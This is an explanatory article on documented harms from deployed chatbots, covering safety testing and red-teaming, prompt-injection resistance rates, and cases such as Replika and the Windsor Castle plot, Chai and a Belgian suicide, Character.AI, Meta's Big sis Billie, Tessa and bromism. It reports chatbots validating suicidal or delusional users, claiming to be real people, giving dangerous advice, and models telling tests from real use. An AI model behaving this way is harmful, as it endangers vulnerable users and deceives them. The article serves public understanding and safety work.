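# Documented harms from deployed chatbots: dangerous advice, sycophantic encouragement and security flaws

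## What a documented chatbot harm is, and how chatbots are tested before release

A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and produce computer code. The best-known chatbot is OpenAI's ChatGPT, and its rivals include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Companion chatbots present the program as a character, friend or partner. Families, doctors, police forces and security researchers have linked chatbots to poisonings, delusions, suicides, killings and leaks of private data.

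In 2024, *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposed defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm, such as injury to someone's health, a breach of rights or damage to property. An AI hazard is a potential harm. The word "indirectly" matters for chatbots because they mostly produce text, and a person usually has to act on that text before anyone is injured. The hardest thing to establish is often how much the text contributed to the outcome. A harm counts as documented when it has left a record that others can examine, such as a saved conversation, a medical report or a company's own account.

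The recorded cases involve dangerous advice, sycophantic encouragement or security flaws. Dangerous advice is false or reckless information that a person acts on, for example about a medicine. A single answer can cause harm, and a specialist who reads it can usually say what is wrong with it.

Encouragement means that a chatbot's replies support a harmful belief or plan, whether the user brought it to the conversation or developed it there. Researchers use "sycophancy" for a model's underlying tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which the user's and chatbot's messages build on each other to reinforce a false belief, though each reply may look harmless on its own. Newspapers use "AI psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use, but it is not a diagnosis.

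A security flaw, or vulnerability, lets someone read, change or do things they should not be able to. The flaw most specific to chatbots is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides text in a web page, email or file and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. A user can fall victim to it even if their own request was sensible. If a researcher reports a flaw before anyone exploits it, the flaw counts as a hazard rather than an incident under the OECD's definitions.

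### From training text to finished product

Developers build chatbots in stages, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples. The model predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when the prediction is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but Bengio and colleagues point out that predicting the next word only partly aligns with giving people accurate, helpful answers.

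Post-training is meant to close that distance. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns from a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, the developer scores the answers, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores, or reward signals, reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules for behaviour, and whether users like it.

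The developer also has to decide how much each signal counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.3 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 80% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.78 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody intended this.

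A chatbot is a product built around one or more trained models. ChatGPT, for example, connects several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other parts. The developer adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Filters check what goes in or comes out and can block it. Memory carries details from earlier conversations into new ones. OpenAI describes its safeguards as layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers (programs that flag unsafe content) around it, and detection of misuse afterwards. Other companies can use the same model through a programming interface, or API, and supply their own system prompt or none, so protections written into one product's system prompt do not carry over to other products that use the model.

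A chatbot can give different answers to the same question. An LLM calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities, so a small difference early in a reply can change the rest of it. The system prompt, stored memories and earlier messages also affect every answer, and they differ between users. Developers change the model too, often without changing its name. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year. This variation makes reported harms harder to check. If a journalist repeats a question and gets a sensible reply, the original log may still be real, and a single alarming screenshot doesn't show how often the chatbot gives that answer.

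### The usual checks and their blind spots

Before release, developers generally combine automated test sets, hands-on testing by experts, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and small trials on real users.

A test set is a collection of prompts with a rule for grading the answers. For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic wrote clearly risky requests, benign ones (for example, about suicide prevention research) and ambiguous ones (such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress). It included benign requests because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on safety but be useless. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of the clearly risky requests and refused fewer than one in a thousand of the benign ones. The grader is commonly another language model, as in the tests OpenAI ran on GPT-5 in 2025. This makes it practical to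 grade thousands of answers, but the grader's mistakes affect the score.

Scores of this kind depend heavily on whether the test consists of single messages or whole conversations. To test conversations, Anthropic's experts describe an imaginary user's aims and tactics, and a second model plays that user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the document in which the company reports its tests of the model, gives results for both. When single messages might indicate a risk of suicide or self-harm, the model's answers were harmless 99.3% of the time. In long conversations on the same subject, it behaved appropriately throughout in only 60% of cases, plus or minus 14 percentage points. That figure rose to 94% when the model was given the system prompt from Anthropic's own chat product.

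None of these percentages measures how often harm happens in ordinary use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built its main safety test from cases that its existing models handled badly, because recent models had come close to full marks on the older tests. It also runs the test without the filters that surround the model in the product. The error rate on the test can therefore be higher than the rate users encounter. Safety tests can also miss problems. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard benchmarks hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

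Expert testers talk to the new model for a while, which OpenAI's staff call a "vibe check". This can catch a shift in tone that nobody thought to write a test for. But it produces an impression rather than a score, and a few specialists at work do not use a chatbot the way a lonely or frightened person does.

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for ways to make a system misbehave. Testers, or programs that play the attacker, adapt their approach to the model, which a fixed test set cannot do. Red-teaming can show that a flaw exists, but finding none is weak evidence that the model is safe, because the result depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success,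 an attacker would still have an even chance of getting through at least once in about 330 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so this is a rough guide. OpenAI also reports how often the model resists a whole series of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts that try to get around its refusals.

Red-teaming can also miss sycophantic encouragement, because red teams mostly imitate people who want something forbidden, and a user who is sliding into a delusion is not attacking the chatbot. In many high-risk conversations, no single message reveals the danger.

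In an A/B test, some users get the new version and others keep the old one, and the developer compares their ratings and habits. This is the only one of the checks that involves real users, but it shows what they prefer, which is a poor measure of harm because people may well like an answer that flatters them. The test is also likely to miss rare harms. If a new version caused a crisis for one user in 100,000, a trial that gave it to 10,000 users would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of including one such person, and a thumbs-up button would not record the crisis.

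Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a system's test results before release and its behaviour afterwards. They do not expect any test to anticipate every failure, because people use these systems in so many ways. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes good test results harder to trust.

### Grades of evidence

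What people learn after release comes from sources of very unequal strength. The table sets out five grades with an example of each.

| Grade | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Company admission | OpenAI wrote that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy when it launched an update in April 2025 | What else the company knows and has not disclosed |
| Chat log | The saved chats of a 19-year-old American who died of an overdose in May 2025 include ChatGPT's answers about the drugs he was using | Whether the log is complete, and whether the answers changed what he did |
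| Clinical report | A forensic psychologist testified that a man in Maine who killed his wife in February 2025 had used ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day | Whether heavy use brought on the illness or was a symptom of it |
| Court finding | A US federal judge ruled in May 2025 that a mother's lawsuit against the companion app Character.AI could go ahead | The facts, in this instance: an early ruling settles only whether the case may continue |
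| Untested allegation | The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT failed to stop the conversation when he spoke of suicide | Everything that the other side disputes |

Each claim in a case is graded separately. When a lawsuit quotes a chat log at length, the quoted words are better evidence than the lawyers' conclusions, but a selection of quotes can still mislead. OpenAI responded to the Raine family that the chatbot had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times in the same transcript. The two accounts can both be accurate, and only the full text would show how the warnings and the failures relate to each other.

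A company's statement is the strongest evidence when it goes against the company's interest. Statements that the product is safe or that the user misused it are weaker evidence because the company is arguing its own case.

### What the developer could have known

A chatbot often reaches the public before its developer understands a given risk well enough to act on it. Three questions help to locate this gap in a particular case.

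It is hard to blame a developer for failing to test for a risk that nobody had described in print before the release. The description could be in a research paper, a news report of an earlier incident or a developer's own publication. Discussions inside the company do not count as print, though they do bear on what the company knew.

One question is whether the developer had measured the specific risk involved, not just a related one. OpenAI had long tested its models on suicide and self-harm, but it did not announce until October 2025 that it was adding emotional reliance on the chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to its standard tests. Outsiders often cannot tell with confidence whether a developer measured a risk. Developers keep much of their internal test data private, so the absence of a published result does not prove that no test took place.

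Some tests can block a chatbot's release, while others only track progress. OpenAI said in 2025 that the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and that it had used its tests for hallucination (inventing facts) and deception mainly to follow general trends. A developer can therefore get a bad result on a test that only tracks progress and still release the product without breaking its own rules.

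A developer can also respond to a bad test result without stopping the launch. In 2026 Anthropic found before release that its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and it fixed most of the problem by changing the system prompt of its chat product. Reviewers of Fable 5.1 later noticed that the model sometimes implicitly validated self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic added instructions against this to the system prompt before launch, which it said partly solved the problem. Those instructions do not apply when companies build on the model through the API, so Anthropic recommended that these companies add comparable safeguards.

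## 2021 to early 2025: early warnings and the first deaths linked to companion chatbots

### Warnings in print before ChatGPT

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's last statement into a question. When a user typed that she was unhappy, ELIZA responded with a question about whether coming there would help her not to be unhappy. People soon believed that the program understood them and was interested in their troubles. Weizenbaum later wrote that very short exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read feelings and understanding into a computer's output became known as the ELIZA effect, and it occurs even in people who know how the program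 works.

Some scholars doubt that ELIZA's users were deceived. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies computational media, has argued that the illusion was so weak that long sessions usually turned into a game, in which users either tried to make the program talk nonsense or helped it stay coherent. An LLM can stay coherent with far less help and sustain a character for weeks, so its users get fewer reminders that they are talking to software.

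Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* in December 2021, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. They set out 21 risks and marked each as "observed" if it had already appeared in practice and "anticipated" if it had not.

Bad medical advice was among the observed risks. Medical practitioners testing a chatbot that ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, had asked it whether a fictitious patient should kill themselves. It answered, "I think you should". Weidinger and colleagues also warned that a model that endorsed harmful behaviour could lead people to do things they would not otherwise have done, especially if they saw it as an authority. They argued that a model that is right 99% of the time might be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people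 would come to rely on the more accurate model.

They classed the risks of human-like chatbots as anticipated. In their invented example, an anxious user asks a chatbot for therapy, and it claims to be a qualified practitioner. They expected people to trust such systems too much and reveal private feelings, which companies could use to build addictive products. They noted that all of this could happen even to users who know the chatbot isn't human.

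None of the 21 headings covers chatbots that go along with whatever the user believes, behaviour that changes over a long conversation, or prompt injection. The closest passage to the first says that false information can make people more confident in an opinion they already hold. The main psychological harm that Weidinger and colleagues attributed to human-like chatbots was disappointment. They wrote that they had probably missed risks that would become visible only with time. A later version of their taxonomy, which *The AI risk repository* (2024) reproduces, still listed unsafe reliance on human-like systems as only an anticipated risk.

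*Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on human-like chatbots, attributes the harm to the effect of a series of exchanges on a user's beliefs and attachments, since each message on its own may be fluent, warm and suited to the moment. It places this harm outside the 2021 categories of toxicity, bias and false statements. This is a little unfair to Weidinger and colleagues, who devoted a chapter to human-like conversation, though they mostly considered users who trust a wrong answer.

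### Windsor Castle, December 2021

In December 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail joined Replika, an app on which users create an artificial companion. On Christmas morning, a police officer found him in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen.

*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) gives the best account of the Chail case, drawing on the chat log and six days of psychiatric evidence. Chail opened his Replika account on 2 December and created a character called Sarai. Three days later he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. On 11 December he said that he would probably die achieving his purpose, and Sarai replied that his purpose was to live. On 13 December he asked whether he was mad or delusional, and it said it did not think so. On 22 December he asked whether he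 could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. Sarai answered that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

Lee (2023), in *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*, reported for the BBC that the chatbot "girlfriend" had encouraged the plot. The log partly supports this, but it cannot show that the chatbot gave Chail his plan, because he bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Hilliard found that Chail had conceived of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and that the psychosis probably began no earlier than September.

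The chatbot more plausibly strengthened an existing intention. Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic said similar things about Replika. Dr Brown, who was treating him, thought that his loneliness, depression and suicidal state had made him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's apparent encouragement. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought that its supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. Yet the same character's messages that seem to have helped lead him to the castle also seem to have helped stop him. Chail told the police that he had given himself up because he remembered the character telling him that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this.

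Chail also knew that Sarai was a chatbot. On 18 December he asked how much of Sarai's love had been a lie, and it replied that it was "a robot through and through". The next day it told him their love was real. Hilliard concluded that Chail sometimes tested reality in this way but did not accept the results.

The judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital, with a further five years on licence. Replika's maker was not a party to the case, and the sentencing remarks contain no response from it.

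### Bing's long sessions, February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and opened it to selected users in more than 169 countries. Within days, users were posting strange conversations with it. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* describes sessions in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient, pleaded for help or angrily ended the chat after a user questioned its answers.

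Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the chatbot's first week, that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The company attributed this to very long sessions, which could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and to the model's tendency to reflect the tone in which people addressed it. Because earlier messages affect every answer, a hostile or romantic exchange makes further hostile or romantic replies more likely.

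On about 17 February Microsoft limited users to five messages per session and 50 per day, as The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) reported. The limit ended conversations before they reached the length at which problems usually began, but it did not correct the model's behaviour.

Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had worked with GPT-4, the model behind the new Bing, for months before OpenAI released it to the public. It acknowledged the trouble with long sessions but presented it as a lesson of the first week, and said that it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". Some had talked to it for two hours. The company argued that it could not develop such a product "solely in the lab". This argument has some merit, but it also means that the first users were testing the product. Their ratings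 would not have revealed the problem, since 71% of the ratings for Bing's AI-written answers were a thumbs-up.

No one is known to have come to serious harm from those conversations, so under the OECD's definitions the episode is closer to a hazard than an incident. It did lead a major developer to acknowledge publicly that a chatbot that behaves well for a few messages may behave differently after many.

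### A death in Belgium, 2023

A few weeks later the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a health researcher in his thirties who had two children. It called him Pierre and his widow Claire to protect the family. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) draws on a two-hour interview with Claire and on the conversations saved on Pierre's phone and computer, which its journalists read.

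Pierre had been growing more anxious about climate change for about two years. He had set aside his doctorate, become very religious and withdrawn from his family. A year before he found the chatbot, Claire had persuaded him to go to an emergency department, where the psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit or treat him. For the last six weeks of his life he talked morning and evening to Eliza, a character on an app called Chai. (Eliza is the app's default character and shares its name with Weizenbaum's program.)

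According to La Libre, Eliza almost always agreed with Pierre's reasoning and never contradicted him. When he worried about his wife and children, it told him they were dead. It wrote that he loved Eliza more than Claire and that the two of them would live together "as one person, in paradise". Pierre proposed sacrificing himself if Eliza would save humanity through artificial intelligence. In their last conversation, it asked why, if he wanted to die, he had not done so sooner.

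Claire is convinced that her husband would still be alive without the chatbot, and a psychiatrist he occasionally saw agrees. Their view deserves weight because they knew him, but nobody can test it, and his distress began long before he used Chai. The log is better evidence for the narrower claim that the chatbot kept playing an affectionate character after he told it he wanted to die.

La Libre wrote that Eliza used ChatGPT's technology, which appears to be a mistake. Chai's founders, William Beauchamp and Thomas Rianlan, told the technology site Vice that they had built their model on GPT-J, a freely available model from EleutherAI, and trained it further themselves. In Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023), Rianlan said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. He meant to be fair to another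 developer, but he was also acknowledging that Chai had trained its model for the quality Claire complained of.

Beauchamp said that his staff had "worked around the clock" after hearing of the death, and that the app would now show a helpful text beneath any discussion that might be unsafe, as Twitter and Instagram did. He sent Vice a picture of the new feature, in which a user asked a character what it thought of suicide and received a crisis line. Vice's journalists then tried the app, and the chatbot still gave them dangerous information when they explicitly asked for help with suicide.

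The fix may have failed so easily because a notice beneath a conversation does not change the chatbot's replies. Social networks show such notices next to posts written by other people, but Chai's own model was writing the harmful text, so the more direct remedy was to change how the model answered.

Chai had about 5 million users by then. The founders told Vice about several rounds of training, but the article mentions no test before Pierre's death of how the model responded to suicidal users. The risk had been public since 2020 through the GPT-3 chatbot's answer about suicide, and a developer could have repeated that test in a few minutes.

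### What companion products had in common

Replika and Chai used the same kind of technology as general assistants such as ChatGPT, but their makers designed them for a different purpose, and each conversation began with a persona. Chai users could write a character's first message, give the character facts to remember and add a prompt to shape its conversations, or they could choose a ready-made character such as "possessive girlfriend". The model then replied as that character. A reply that suits the character may be bad for the user. For example, a character's jealousy of the user's wife would be ordinary in a love story, but it is harmful when the user is an isolated man whose family is trying to reach him.

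The characters also offered affection, often unprompted. Sarai brought up role play a week after Chail joined Replika, and suggested a romantic one. According to Vice, Replika advertised a companion "who cares", and some users complained that it sent sexual messages after they had said they weren't interested. Companion companies were building displays of emotion into their products while OpenAI and Google were training their chatbots not to present themselves as beings with emotions, because doing so is misleading and potentially harmful.

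Memory let a user's relationship with a chatbot continue from day to day, which a single session with ELIZA could not do. It also meant that users could lose that relationship. In early 2023, Replika restricted erotic role play in a change meant to protect users, but some who had come to depend on it suffered mental health crises, and the company restored the feature for some of them.

Finally, no one else appears to have been following these conversations. A friend who hears talk of suicide can call someone, and a therapist has colleagues and professional duties. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. Claire knew that her husband was talking to Eliza, but she learned what they had discussed only after he died. There is no public evidence that anyone at either company saw the messages in time to intervene.

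### Two children on Character.AI

Character.AI let users chat with a large number of characters, many of them from films, books and games. In November 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Colorado died by suicide after extensive conversations with several of its chatbots. She had confided her suicidal thoughts mainly to one modelled on Hero, a character in the video game *Omori*. Other chatbots, including some modelled on characters from children's series such as Harry Potter, exchanged sexually explicit messages with her and often began these exchanges. This account comes from reports of her chats, and no court has made findings about it.

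Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. According to her lawsuit, he had become intensely attached to one of the company's chatbots, modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and had withdrawn from the people around him. In one of his last conversations with the chatbot, after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, it asked him to "come home to me as soon as possible, my love". A judge allowed the case to proceed in May 2025, and the parties later settled before trial.

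Nobody can know how Setzer understood that message. It did not mention death, and a model playing a distant lover might produce such a line in any conversation. But Replika's character had agreed to be united with Chail in death, and Chai's had promised Pierre a life together in paradise. In each case, a different company's chatbot, playing a romantic role, answered talk of dying with talk of being together. These cases were well publicised, so they do not show how common such replies are, but they do suggest that the problem came from the romantic role as well as from any one company's model.

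*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) reported that a Character.AI spokesperson would not comment on the lawsuit but said the company prominently tells users that its characters are not real people and has safeguards for children. The company has since further limited children's access. The reminder addresses only part of the problem. Chail had asked his chatbot directly whether it was real, received a truthful answer and remained attached. Weidinger and colleagues had predicted this, writing that people respond socially to human-like chatbots even when they know the chatbots are not human.

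The danger had been in the news for months before both deaths, since La Libre published its report in March 2023. It is less clear what Character.AI had tested by then. Garcia's lawsuit alleged that the product was "untested".

### Thongbue Wongbandue and "Big sis Billie"

Telling the user that he was talking to a chatbot might have been enough in other circumstances, but by early 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey whose friends called him Bue, had had a stroke in 2017. His wife had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away.

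On Facebook Messenger he came across Big sis Billie, a character Meta itself had created. It was a variant of one the company had launched in 2023 with the model Kendall Jenner and billed as a supportive older sister. The family gave Horwitz the full transcript. Bue's first message was the single letter "T", apparently a typing error. The chatbot soon became flirtatious. Bue told it that he had had a stroke and was confused, and he never asked for romantic role play. When it said it had feelings beyond "sisterly love", he suggested that they wait and meet first. It proposed a visit that weekend. He repeatedly asked whether it was real, and it said it was, then gave him a street address in New York and a door code.

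On 25 March he packed a suitcase. His wife hid his phone, his daughter tried to talk him out of going, and the police told the family they could not stop him. He fell while hurrying to the station in the dark and injured his head and neck. He died on 28 March after three days on life support.

He died from a fall, which a man in his condition might have had anywhere, but the link between the messages and the journey is unusually clear. The log contains the invitation, the address and the assurances that persuaded him. Bing's model drifted after many messages, but this whole transcript is only about a thousand words long, so limits on session length would probably not have helped.

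Meta had put a notice at the top of the chat warning that the messages were generated by AI and that some might be inaccurate, but it scrolled off the screen after the first few replies. The letters "AI" remained in small type below the character's name, and a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the name. Bue's daughter thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real.

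Meta declined to comment on the death or to explain why it let chatbots tell users that they were real people. The company said only that the character was not Jenner and did not claim to be her. Four months after Bue died, the character was still proposing in-person dates when a Reuters reporter tested it.

### What Meta had decided

Microsoft could say that it had not foreseen how people would use Bing, and Chai could say that it had acted as soon as it heard of a death. It was harder for Meta to defend itself in this way because it had written its decisions down. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which staff and contractors used to decide which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the company's chatbots.

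Under these standards, it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The document included sample lines for romantic role play with a minor, and Meta offered its chatbots to anyone aged 13 or over. The rules barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but let them give false medical information, on the grounds that Meta had no policy requiring accuracy. Horwitz found no restriction in the rules on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users, so Big sis Billie's messages to Bue did not break them.

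According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. In Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters report, Meta spokesman Andy Stone confirmed that the document was authentic. He said the examples involving children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently.

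Rules that so many departments had approved seem unlikely to have been simply an error. However, the document does not show how often chatbots gave the replies it permitted, and it states that those replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". Meta kept the provisions that let chatbots give false information and engage in romantic role play with adults, so the changes it announced would not have covered someone like Bue.

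Evidence about who made these choices is weaker. Two people told Horwitz that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had scolded managers for rolling out companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made them boring. In January 2026 a New Mexico court released internal documents that the state's attorney general had filed in a lawsuit against Meta. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) reported that, according to the filing, Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to companion chatbots that safety staff had warned could engage in sexual interactions. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reported from the same material that he had opposed "explicit" conversations with minors but had also rejected parental controls. Stone said that the state's account was inaccurate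 and relied on selected documents, according to International Business Times UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. The state did choose which documents to file, but if its account of the warnings is right, Meta's staff had identified the risk to children before the company gave them access.

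## 2023 to 2026: dangerous advice about food, drugs and medicines

Many people now ask chatbots questions they might once have asked a pharmacist. In a 2026 poll by KFF, an American health research organisation, about a third of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about their physical health in the past year. A wrong answer can injure someone even if they have no attachment to a chatbot character.

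### A helpline and a recipe generator, 2023

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was closing its human-staffed helpline and directing people to a chatbot called Tessa. Few chatbots of the time had better evidence behind them. Researchers had written Tessa's lessons on body image in advance and tested the chatbot in a randomised trial of 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. Preoccupation with weight and shape fell more among women who used Tessa than among those on a waiting list.

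In late May Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder herself, tried Tessa and posted its answers online. It had advised her to eat fewer calories than she burned and to weigh herself every week. This advice can worsen an eating disorder, though a doctor might give it to an overweight patient. Tessa's users were likely to include people with eating disorders, since it was an eating-disorder charity's chatbot. NEDA took it offline within days.

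NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported that Cass, the company operating Tessa, had added generative AI to the chatbot's question-and-answer feature after the researchers designed it. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change. Cass's chief executive said the contract allowed it. The trial's result may have been sound, but it applied to a version that answered from a script, not the one visitors were using in 2023.

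That August, the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave was offering a "meal-bot" that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to suggest recipes for customers' leftovers. Users began entering things that were not food. When the political commentator Liam Hehir listed some household cleaning products, the bot gave him a recipe for a drink made from them and recommended it as refreshing. Mixing them would have released a toxic gas.

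The supermarket told the Guardian that a small minority had used the tool inappropriately, and that its terms warned users that no human had reviewed the recipes. Hehir was testing the bot, and nobody is known to have made the drink, so this episode, like Tessa's, was a hazard rather than an incident. But the bot had one narrow task, and a list of permitted foods would have prevented the recipe. Without one, the model wrote a recipe from these ingredients as it would from any others.

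### Google's AI Overviews

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. The feature places an AI-written summary above the ordinary search results. Within days, users were sharing an answer that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese from sliding off, and another that recommended eating one small rock a day. The glue advice came from a joke posted on the forum Reddit about 11 years earlier. The rock advice came from an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion that a geology company had republished on its website.

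An ordinary search result would have shown the reader where the joke came from. AI Overviews retrieves web pages that seem relevant and has a model summarise them, and the summary leaves out the username, masthead and tone that would have shown it was a joke. The problem is worst for questions that serious writers have never answered. Almost nobody had published anything on how many rocks to eat, so the satire was among the few pages that matched.

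In a post at the end of May, Liz Reid, Google's head of search, wrote that the company had tested the feature extensively before launch, including by red-teaming and with samples of typical searches. She added that nothing compares with millions of people using it for new kinds of searches. Google then restricted the use of satire and forum posts and strengthened its protections for health questions. Reid also reported that Google had found content policy violations in fewer than one in seven million searches that produced an overview. This figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because an answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy. She also said, correctly, that some of the worst screenshots were fake.

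By January 2026 the errors were harder to spot. A Guardian investigation found an overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK said this was the opposite of the right advice, because patients who cannot keep their weight up may become too weak for chemotherapy or surgery. Other overviews gave "normal" ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. A person with serious liver disease could have mistaken their results for normal and skipped a follow-up appointment.

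Google said that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots and that the overviews linked to reputable sources, but it removed the overviews for some of the liver searches. Errors in the liver overviews are harder to spot than a recommendation to eat rocks, because a patient cannot easily tell that a plausible range of numbers does not apply to them.

### Bromide in place of salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the patient's doctors published in a medical journal in August 2025, is the best clinical account of an injury after chatbot advice. It describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first said he took no medicines or supplements.

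The man had read about the harmful effects of table salt, which is sodium chloride. Everything he could find was about reducing sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting chloride out of his diet instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

Bromide builds up in the body and interferes with nerve cells, causing an illness called bromism. Bromism was once fairly common because many sedatives and other over-the-counter remedies contained bromide. By some estimates, it contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions in the early 20th century. It became rare after American regulators removed bromide from these products between 1975 and 1989, so a doctor today might never have seen a case.

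The first clue was a blood test that seemed to show far too much chloride, although the man had been avoiding it. Large amounts of bromide can register as chloride on common laboratory equipment. His doctors consulted poison-control specialists and concluded that bromism was the most likely cause. A dedicated test later measured 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre of blood, more than 200 times the upper limit of the reference range.

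During his first day in hospital, the man became more paranoid and began to see and hear things that weren't there. He was very thirsty but distrusted the water staff offered him. After he tried to escape, the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him risperidone, an antipsychotic. They also gave him intravenous fluids and replaced the salts he lacked. As his mind cleared, he told them about the bromide and about his recent acne, tiredness, poor sleep and unsteady movement. He stayed for three weeks, came off risperidone before he left, and was still well two weeks later.

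The medical evidence for the poisoning is very strong, but there is much less evidence about ChatGPT's part in it because the doctors never had the man's chat log. He told them he had read that bromide could replace chloride. They thought ChatGPT's answer was probably about another use, such as cleaning, in which case it was true but did not apply to his use of bromide. They inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

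When the doctors asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. The answer said that context mattered, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their test shows that ChatGPT could produce such an answer, but not that the patient received the same one. He may have mentioned food, or he may have asked only about chemistry and applied the answer to his diet himself. Either way, asking him what the substitute was for would probably have exposed the mistake.

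Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reported that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of use, under which users should not treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. The company added that it trains its products to prompt people to seek such advice. The man could not have learned from a general notice which particular statement was dangerous.

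### Sam Nelson, May 2025

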